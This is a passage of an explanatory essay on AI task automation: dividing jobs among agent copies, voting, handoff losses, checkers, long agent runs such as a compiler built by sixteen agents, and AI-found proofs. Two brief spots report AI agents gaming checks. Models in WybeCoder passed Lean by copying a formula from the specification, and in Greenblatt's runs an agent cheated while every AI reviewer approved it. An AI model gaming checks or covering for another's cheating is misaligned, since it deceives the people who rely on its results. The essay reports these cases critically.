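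This remaining weakness matters more in some jobs than in others. Patel cites bank tellers and travel agents as jobs predictable enough to automate before modern AI. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful.

The cost of training a model on every work task depends on how narrowly tasks are defined. The US government's O*NET database describes roughly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. At the earlier high-end price of $4.7 million per procedure, training a model on all of them would cost about $89 billion, which is tiny compared with the world's wages. But the descriptions are broad. One accounting task, for example, is to prepare detailed reports on audit findings, which every firm and client may want done differently. If each task had 1,000 versions that needed separate training, the total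 would be $89 trillion.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task, found in late 2025 that the ten most common tasks made up roughly a quarter of use, with the rest spread over thousands of others. We can't infer from these figures how people divide their working time, since people bring AI the tasks it is good at.

A simple calculation shows why the shape of the tail matters so much. Suppose work consists of a million kinds of task, and the *r*th most common occurs in proportion to 1/*r*, as word frequencies roughly do. The share covered by training on the *k* most common kinds is then

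(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

Training on the top 1,000 tasks would cover 52% of the work, the top 10,000 would cover 68%, and the top 100,000 would cover 84%. Each further 16 percentage points would require training on ten times as many tasks. By Amdahl's law, doing 84% of the work instantly would make the whole only about six times faster if people still did the rest.

If frequency instead fell with the square of the rank, the top 1,000 kinds would cover 99.9%. People who favour the first answer seem to picture work more like this, while the work of Patel's biologist, who makes a hundred small judgments a day, is closer to the long tail. Neither side has measured how frequency falls with rank. Transfer also matters, because a model trained on one kind of task can often do similar kinds without training on them.

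The trade in expert-made data suggests that AI companies have limited trust in models to carry skills over to new tasks. Patel says the suppliers of demonstrations, grading rubrics and practice environments earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects tens of billions soon. Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for consultants to produce market research templates. Companies would have less reason to buy such specific examples if a model that could draft one kind of filing could reliably draft the others.

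Patel thinks the speed at which competitors catch up is another sign that data drives most progress. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can copy a model's answers through its public interface, he argues, but they can't copy training tricks that way. The short gap is suggestive, but competitors also hire each other's researchers and read the same papers, so training tricks can spread too.

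### Whether the gap is closing

The gap in generalization has been closing fast on new problems that fit into a session. Models took about five years to reach 75% on the original ARC-AGI. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to about 90% in roughly a year, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% about six months after the test came out. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AIs can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The models tested in *OMEGA* also did worst at creating new ideas.

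There is less public evidence about how efficiently frontier models learn during training. Small models have made clear progress on narrow problems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned from about 1,000 puzzles, with no pretraining, in an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on that test's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition.

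Developers can also get more out of ordinary text. Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model could learn from pairs of related documents, write new documents and then train on those too. For models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much original text. Like the long reasoning in the ARC games, the method uses extra computing power to make up for scarce data.

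If frontier training were becoming much more efficient, we might expect companies to need less expert data for each new skill. Total spending on that data can't show whether they do, because a company that needs half as many examples per skill may decide to teach four times as many skills. A better measure would be how many expert examples successive models need to reach the same standard on the same unfamiliar task.

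## Dividing a job among many copies

Models do best on short, self-contained problems, so one way to use them on a long job is to divide it into such problems and give each one to a separate copy. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026) that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer.

An hour spent debugging one failing test can hardly be divided, because each action depends on everything the programmer has just seen. A day spent writing a simple browser game divides a little better, but whoever writes the game's rules often needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project usually has parts that different people can build at the same time, such as an online shop's checkout and its inventory panel. Cotra suspects that most very long software projects are made up of many projects of a few weeks each, much as a hundred-question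 arithmetic test is a hundred 30-second tasks. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may not divide this way.

If every large project could be fully divided into smaller tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Manager AIs would divide up the work, other AIs would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no single agent had to understand the whole. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people with no sense of the whole could carry it out might take two months. But AIs are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than a human team would, so the approach might work surprisingly well for a lot of software.

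Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create the program that became Google Docs, had already argued against this view in late 2025. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he compares that project with a much larger one. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. At his later company, Scalyr, dozens of engineers spent ten years on a system that ran across thousands of servers. Fixing its problems one by one would have been hopeless, so senior engineers had to look at a month of failures and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. This took years of experience with that particular system.

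Newman's main objection is that a programmer who finishes one piece of a project learns things that help with the rest. She understands the existing code a little better, or has found a handy way to test it. She may have noticed something that, together with twenty other small observations, will eventually make her rethink the whole design. If a separate copy does the piece and then loses its memory, none of that knowledge carries over to the rest of the project. Newman's forecast is out of date, since it started from models that could manage two-hour tasks, but the objection applies to longer tasks too.

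A commenter who does language-model research replied that projects in that field usually last three or four months, and rarely more than nine, and that AI research may therefore be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. That would support the third answer, which depends on AIs automating only AI research at first.

Cotra and Newman mainly disagree about how much of what a worker learns can go into the records. Years earlier, the research organization Ought studied this by having people work briefly on small parts of a problem and pass written results to others. A person who has only a few minutes must spend much of that time reading. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of Redwood Research's essay on large software tasks pointed out that AIs are far better than people at absorbing a clear written description of a complicated situation. Experience with human teams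 may therefore make dividing a job look harder than it is for AIs, although fast reading doesn't help with observations that nobody recorded.

### Voting on every step

Dividing a job also lets a system correct errors before they spread. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and through a million steps essentially never. But if each step is a separate question, several copies can answer it, and the system can accept an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of any other.

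Let *p* be the chance that a copy votes for the right answer, and suppose that there is only one wrong answer and that copies make their errors independently. Any series of votes that elects the right answer contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. If we swap the right and wrong votes, we get a series that elects the wrong answer, and it is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

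1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^*k* to 1. At *k* = 3 that is about 970,000 to 1, or roughly one wrong decision per million steps, so a million-step job succeeds about 36% of the time. At *k* = 4 the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the job succeeds 99% of the time. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, so raising *k* from 3 to 4 adds only one vote per step, from 3.1 to 4.1.

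Less accurate models need many more votes. A model that is right 90% of the time needs *k* = 8, which takes about ten votes per step, to have a 98% chance of finishing a million steps. A model that is right 60% of the time needs *k* = 40 and about 200 votes per step to have a 91% chance of finishing. If the model is wrong more often than right, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

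In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this method with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading models working alone failed with more than five or six disks, and the shortest solution for six takes 63 moves.

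MAKER used fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for every move. Each copy received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. With *k* = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

It also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign that the model had become confused. The error rate was about one in a thousand for short answers but about one in ten for those over roughly 700 tokens.

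The job had to be split into very small steps because copies can outvote an error only if the correct ones give matching answers. Two copies will often agree on one move but almost never on a sequence of 1,000. The researchers' cost formula implies that, at 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had consistently gotten even one of the million moves wrong, the whole run would have failed. Real work may contain many steps that a model consistently gets wrong. If one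 copy overlooks a lease clause that changes the depreciation, most of the others probably will too.

Meyerson and colleagues also gave MAKER the strategy and told it what counted as a step. They did this to separate following a plan from making one, and they acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. They have since started on a version that divides problems itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But an accountant spends much of her week working out what the steps should be. Voting can make a model very reliable at things it usually gets right, but getting it to do things it usually gets wrong is a different problem.

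### What a handoff loses

MAKER passed the position of every disk from one copy to the next, so each new copy had all the information it needed. Most jobs are too complicated for this, so an agent that hands over unfinished work has to summarize it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to argue that this puts teams at a disadvantage. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* everything one agent has in its context, and *M* a message that it writes from *C*. Then

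*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. An agent that has all of *C* could always write the same message to itself and then do whatever the next agent would have done with it, so at its best it can't do worse than the pair.

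The argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of its context, which real models don't do. So Tran and Kiela also compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts from different places. Each team as a whole got the same number of thinking tokens (units of the text a model writes while it reasons) as the single agent. They used two open models and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

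With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average. The five team designs scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, three of the designs came within a percentage point of the single agents, but a chain of agents that each did one step of the reasoning was still four points behind. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason.

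Of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chain got 72 right that a single agent missed, and missed 124 that the single agent got right. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other names as the single agent, which helped when the single agent had overlooked the right one. But it also tended to drift from the question.

Tran and Kiela then replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent still did better than the chain when 30% of the words were replaced, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it. So a chain can help when one agent struggles to separate good information from bad, though office files are rarely as corrupted as those in the 70% test.

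#### Two theorems and a ledger

Two theorems about teams of agents seem to contradict each other. Ao and colleagues proved that a team can't do better than one decision-maker who has everything the team knows, unless the agents get new information from outside. Tang and colleagues proved that a team's relative advantage over a single agent grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, trace the contradiction to different assumptions. Ao and colleagues assume a decision-maker with unlimited capacity that never gets confused by a long context. Tang and colleagues give their team several independent attempts at every step and don't count the extra work against it. Suppose one agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Three independent agents will almost always include one with the right answer, and a selector that recognizes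 it 99% of the time raises the success rate per step to about 99%. Over 100 steps, the single agent succeeds 0.6% of the time and the team 36%. But the team has made three times as many attempts, and its advantage comes from repeating the work rather than dividing it.

Anchan and Sen's own model weighs two costs. A single agent makes more errors as its context fills up, while a chain of fresh agents loses something at every handoff. In a simplified version, let *q* be the amount by which the single agent's chance of error rises with each further step, and *h* the extra chance of failure from one handoff. Over *L* steps, the single agent's extra errors add up to about *qL*²/2. Handing off after every step costs about *hL*. The chain is therefore better when

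*L* > 2*h*/*q*

If *q* is 0.2 percentage points and *h* is 2, the chain becomes the better choice at about 20 steps, or 22 once we count the time each new agent spends with the previous agent's notes in its context. The chain does better still if it hands off less often. With *m* steps per agent, the loss per step is about *qm*/2 + *h*/*m*, which is lowest at *m* = √(2*h*/*q*), or between four and five steps in this example.

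To test the model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as one releasing a sum that the bank had put on hold up to twelve transactions before. The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the twelve latest transactions. Both systems did the same 100 ledgers at each length.

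| Transactions in the ledger | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent failed on 2.7% of transactions when its context was nearly empty and on 71% when it held more than 36,000 tokens. Anchan and Sen measured this decline in accuracy and the errors added by a handoff separately, then used both measurements to predict how often the chain would get every transaction right, leaving out percentage fees. The predictions were within nine percentage points of the actual results at all three ledger lengths. On the longest ledgers, the chain also read about a tenth as much text as the single agent, because it didn't have to reread the whole history at every step.

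The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but Anchan and Sen tested no ledger shorter than 20. They therefore confirmed which system does better on long ledgers, but not where the crossover happens. They also settled some details of the analysis after the runs. And a system that gets 10% of long ledgers right is no use to an accountant, because a spreadsheet would get them all right.

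The chain's agents worked one after another, so the extra copies saved no time through parallel work. A single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its context every five transactions would have done the same thing. The chain's advantage should also shrink as models get better at handling long contexts, because a smaller *q* moves the crossover towards longer jobs.

An earlier test by Anchan and Sen suggests that long contexts don't damage every ability equally. They put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The model's arithmetic hardly changed, but in about a quarter of cases it left out the answer line the instruction asked for. The number was still right in most of these cases. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might have fixed this without a second agent.

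Small losses also build up over many handoffs. If each handoff has a 1% chance of ruining the job, a job with 100 handoffs has a 37% chance of success. A million-step job would need handoffs that fail at most about once in a million times. MAKER could manage that because the positions of 20 disks describe the puzzle completely, but nobody can write such a complete description of a client relationship.

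### Teams against single agents

The theory suggests that teams should do well when the parts of a job depend little on each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on a wider range of work. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and way of organizing agents, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team shared a budget of steps equal to a single agent's.

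| Kind of work | Single agent | Team of agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

In financial analysis, the team's coordinator divided the research among several agents and combined their results. The agents could follow different sources at once, while a single agent worked through them one at a time and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough. All four team designs beat the single agent by at least 57%.

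All four did worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, and the table shows the best of them. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. One team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The team used up its budget on messages.

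Every team design also made software repair worse, by 2 to 15%, although Kim and colleagues tried only 20 problems per combination. Across tasks, extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark. If that pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, but they will also make harder tasks feasible, and teams might help with those. The pattern comes from 2025 AI models, and the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores.

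How the team was organized also mattered. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose agents never checked each other and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked results before combining them, according to an estimate based on the agents' logs.

#### Who decides how to divide the work

In Cotra's picture, manager AIs would work out how to split a project. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design their own teams of agents. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer usually worked better than using the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which some teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did clearly better.

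The researchers then designed a task that was ideal for a team. Each problem gave 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of several investors' purchases and sales. The model had to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, then pick the investor who reached it first or last. Each investor's result can be calculated separately, and most of the price table is irrelevant to each calculation.

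The automatic systems still gained at most 6.6 percentage points over the vote. A hand-designed team of agents raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% and cost only about 16% more. One agent read the problem and listed its parts. For each investor, a second agent then looked up the relevant prices and a third did the calculations. Ordinary Python code passed work between the agents and made the final comparison, so some of the improvement may come from the code rather than the division of labour.

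The weaker GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6% with the same design. It made too many mistakes looking up prices and calculating, even on a small piece of the job.

The automatic systems mostly failed to divide the work. In one of them, GPT-5 agents with different assigned roles agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, and the system did about as well when every agent was a general assistant. Another system searched for good ways to organize agents, and half of its final designs asked the same question three times and combined the answers. These systems could use any number of copies, but they needed a person to work out how to divide the problem. Models have improved since, and stronger ones may be better at managing the work. Still, working out how to split an unfamiliar job looks a lot like the kind of problem on which models generalize worst.

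#### Averages at equal budgets

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compared results from nine studies, including the three described here that tested team designs. On average, communicating teams scored 3.2 percentage points lower than a model that answered once, and 4.2 points lower than models that answered several times or had a similar budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a model that answered several times. These averages cover whatever designs the researchers chose to test, including many poor ones, so they are weak evidence of how a well-designed team would do on a suitable job.

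They also don't show that extra copies are useless. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single copy of a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly, a vote among five copies got 74.7%, and a debate among five copies got 71.5%. Copies that see the same question have no new facts to share, so debate mainly gives them a chance to abandon correct answers.

A real team differs from this because its members know different things. One accountant has spoken to the client and another to the bank, and neither can do the job without the other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried to imitate this by giving each copy of an open model only part of the evidence. The copies had to combine their parts to solve the problem, but after debating they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. One experiment with one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that AIs may have trouble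 pooling what they know even when they are free to share it.

Comparisons at equal budgets also leave out time. If four agents read four sets of company filings at once, they may finish in a quarter of the time one agent would take, even if the total cost is the same. For an employer with a deadline, that could be worth losing a few points of accuracy. Running agents in parallel would help much less on a job where each step has to wait for the one before.

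### Searching a large database

Searching a large database may be the easiest kind of work to divide. If 1,000 agents each spent 20 hours searching DNA databases for unfamiliar enzymes, they would work 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The agents can look in different places and report only what seems promising, so they need to know very little about each other's work. They also bring in new information from the database, so the theorem about a single decision-maker who knows everything the team knows isn't an argument against using them.

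If the search turned up something new, how much credit the agents deserved would depend on how much people had guided them. Agents that chose where to look and recognized what was unusual would have done much of what a biologist does. If people had already narrowed the search, the agents' main contribution would be doing years of reading in less than a day.

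## Many attempts and cheap checking

A search by many agents is useful only if someone can tell a real discovery from a false lead. If a program can do that quickly and with little compute, even a model that usually fails can be worth running. With a good checker, the right answer has to turn up only once, whereas voting on single steps works only if the model is right more often than wrong.

Suppose each try at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

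1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, one try fails 95% of the time, but 20 tries produce at least one success 64% of the time, and 100 tries do so 99.4% of the time. The first success takes 20 tries on average, which costs $40 at $2 per try. But if a person has to spend ten minutes reading each answer, checking 20 answers takes her more than three hours, and her time costs far more than the model's.

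The tries are rarely independent. If a model with an average success rate of 5% has a 5% chance on every problem, 100 tries would solve nearly all of them. But the same average could mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others, so 100 tries would be no better than one. Greenblatt notes in the Redwood Research essay on large software tasks that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, not luck on any one task. Simple repetition therefore helps less than the formula implies. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its work can do better, because each try builds on the last.

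### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the checker passes every correct answer but also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *p* and *f* are both 5%, about 51% of accepted answers are right. Out of 1,000 tries, the checker would accept all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. More tries don't improve this share. The table gives the share for other values.

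| Success rate per try | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Passes 0.5% | Passes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 50% | 98% |

Harder problems therefore need better checkers. A checker that works well for a model that succeeds half the time is nearly useless for one that succeeds once in 200 tries. A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checks that each pass 5% of wrong answers would together pass 0.25%, which would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from the earlier 51% to 95%.

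The formula also assumes that wrong answers pass by accident. But an agent that keeps revising its work until it passes will sometimes find an answer that passes for a bad reason. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *WybeCoder*, even with a nearly perfect checker. Models wrote short programs along with proofs that the programs met a specification. Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, then accepted or rejected each one. The best setup ran 16 independent copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on each problem and solved 74% of one set of problems.

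But some specifications already contained a formula for the answer. When the problem was to count the numbers below a threshold, one program just returned the counting formula from the specification. Its proof was trivial and correct, so Lean accepted it. The researchers had to write rules against such shortcuts and use another AI to enforce them.

Ordinary software tests are much less strict than Lean. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it was, because it had too few tests or was badly formatted or poorly written.

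### Greenblatt's experiments

Greenblatt tested how much agents could do when they could check their own work. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay, he describes giving them two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. He also gave them a hard AI research task, optimization problems that interested theorists at the Alignment Research Center, a few of METR's less well-specified tasks, and the job of finding and exploiting security holes in well-defended software. He kept the exact tasks private.

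He wrote his own scaffold, which mostly divided the work among agents and made up for their tendency to stop early. He also spent one or two hours writing guidance on what to aim for, which measures to use and what infrastructure to build on. He reused much of this guidance for other tasks. After that, the agents worked almost entirely alone. Changing the prompts and settings made surprisingly little difference.

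In the software projects, the agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Even 12 months is only a third of the smallest project size he gave, so the agents made a lot of progress but did far less than a human team would have done.

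The code quality was low, though Greenblatt later found methods that he thought would have made most of it acceptable. The agents often chose poorly what to work on next, and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvements. He had to remind them which measures mattered, push them to continue and tell them to clean up their code, although he had already included all this in his instructions. He guessed that 15 minutes of human advice per day would help a lot, because many mistakes were obvious to someone who hardly knew the project. But the agents weren't very good at using advice.

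The agents did much worse on the AI research task, where they had to improve something that experts had already optimized. Greenblatt tentatively estimated their progress as equal to between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents struggled to find good ideas and to decide how long to spend on each one. They mostly made small adjustments, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish. They could measure their results here too, but that wasn't enough when the next improvement required a good idea.

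### Why self-checking helps so much

Greenblatt attributes the success of the software projects to a loop in which the agents write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and then improve the tests. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so the agents can repair it before it ruins the project.

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps correctly. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, that chance rises to 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it has a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly. Greenblatt expects time horizons on such tasks to grow faster and faster because a model that could recover from every mistake would have no limit on the length of project it could complete.

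He distinguishes three kinds of task. On the easiest kind, an AI can easily check its own work as it goes. On the second, a developer can score the finished work for training, but the AI has no good way to check it while working. The third kind is hard for anyone to check. Because the easiest tasks are easy to check, developers can train models on them, and the models can then keep testing and improving their work on the job.

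Greenblatt had the impression that performance drops much more between the first two kinds than between the last two. If he is right, training can't be the main explanation, because developers can train models on both of the first two kinds. Most of the advantage would have to come from checking during the work.

He estimated that models' 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he guessed that the best internal models matched an AI company's own engineers on tasks of only about five hours, if tasks were picked at random with more weight on the valuable ones. Better models have come out since, but the contrast between the two kinds of work matters more here than either number.

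According to *My picture of the present in AI*, some long runs still failed because agents gave up too early, became convinced of something false, or gave other agents instructions that left out necessary information. Sometimes an agent cheated and every agent that reviewed its work said the cheating was acceptable. A person who knew little about the project could often catch such problems. Extra AI reviewers are therefore much less useful than the calculation for two independent checks implies.

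### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a similar experiment he ran in early 2026. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions for a processor. They worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile Linux for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

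The agents divided up the work without a manager. Each agent picked what looked like the next most obvious problem and created a small file to tell the others which problem it was working on. When it finished, it merged its changes into the shared code, and a new session began with an empty context. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He wrote that the checker had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to make such changes harder to merge. He also kept the test output short so that it didn't fill the agents' contexts.

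The compiler also had serious faults:

- It couldn't produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it called on GCC, an established compiler, for that part.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
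- It failed to compile some projects, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes his view that AI was automating the writing of code, which made software design and long-term maintenance more important.

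A C compiler is close to an ideal case for this method. Programmers have already written many C compilers, the language has a detailed standard, and large collections of tests exist. A new business system starts with none of these.

### Rebuilding existing programs

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a larger benchmark developed with METR, produced similar results. It gives an AI a working program and its documentation but not its source code, and the AI has to write a new program that behaves identically. The AI can run the original any number of times, so it can find out almost anything about what the new program should do. The 25 programs include cryptography tools, programming-language interpreters and software for biologists.

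Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests on average, so an AI can't succeed by storing the expected answers. Each solution is scored on a separate computer that doesn't have the original program, and it counts only if it passes every test.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, so even at the low end the AI cost less than $4 per hour of human work. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, for an obscure command that edits dates. They count as failures under the strict rule, though few users would notice the difference.

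An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results. Models may have seen some of the original code in training, but they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they apparently had memorized. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had already described the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

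### Easy to check or easy to delegate?

A commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought that these projects succeed largely because they are easy to divide. A long series of programmers, each working for a few days and then leaving, might finish a project that would take one person years. To rebuild an existing program, each newcomer could pick one failing test, look at what the original does, fix the problem and check that nothing else has broken. The commenter suggested that, in that sense, the AI's real time horizon might be a few days or a week.

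This explanation also predicts the AIs' faults, since a large team working this way would make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain. If the commenter is right, we shouldn't expect equally good results on tasks that are easy to check but hard to hand to someone with little context, and better training would help less than the long time horizons suggest.

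Carlini's project provides some evidence that parallel copies help less when the work can't be split into separate pieces, even if the result is easy to check. The 16 agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then they tried to compile Linux, which was just as easy to check but was effectively one giant test. Every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so 16 agents were no better than one.

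Carlini solved this by dividing the task for the agents. He had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler compile only a random selection of files. If the system failed to run, the fault had to involve one of those files, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files.

Greenblatt broadly agreed with the commenter but thought the economic effect could still be large. An AI that could only do a week's work at a time might speed up AI research a lot if companies could divide big projects into pieces of that size, even if this took much extra labour. The amount of extra labour is uncertain and probably varies a great deal between projects.

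### New proofs

Mathematics is a good test of the commenter's explanation, because a proof can be easy to check even if it doesn't break into hundreds of pieces that can be worked on separately. AIs have also proved much more in mathematics than routine engineering could explain. The mathematician Gil Kalai wrote in November that there were major AI-driven results in all areas of the subject (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026).

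The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with a method that takes time proportional to *n*^1.9992. The paper also refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers the smaller 3SUM exponent alone would save less than 2% of the time.

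Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. Claude found the algorithm by starting from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an older identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and leaving out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Leaving out operations doesn't work well for most fast multiplication methods, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities without success. They simplified and extended Claude's algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

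The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and how many edges the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another might need. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that it never needs more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape where the shortest route between two corners was 5% over this limit. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in those two numbers was always enough, and they disagreed about what to expect.

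In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that no polynomial in the size of a polytope, a shape with flat sides, can bound the number of edges on the shortest path between two of its corners. The proof, in a 57-page paper, passed a check in Lean. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems such as how to route deliveries, moves along these edges, so on some problems it can't avoid a very long path. In the same batch, OpenAI released a solution to what Huiberts counts as the other big open problem in optimization, finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming.

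#### What the proofs show about new ideas

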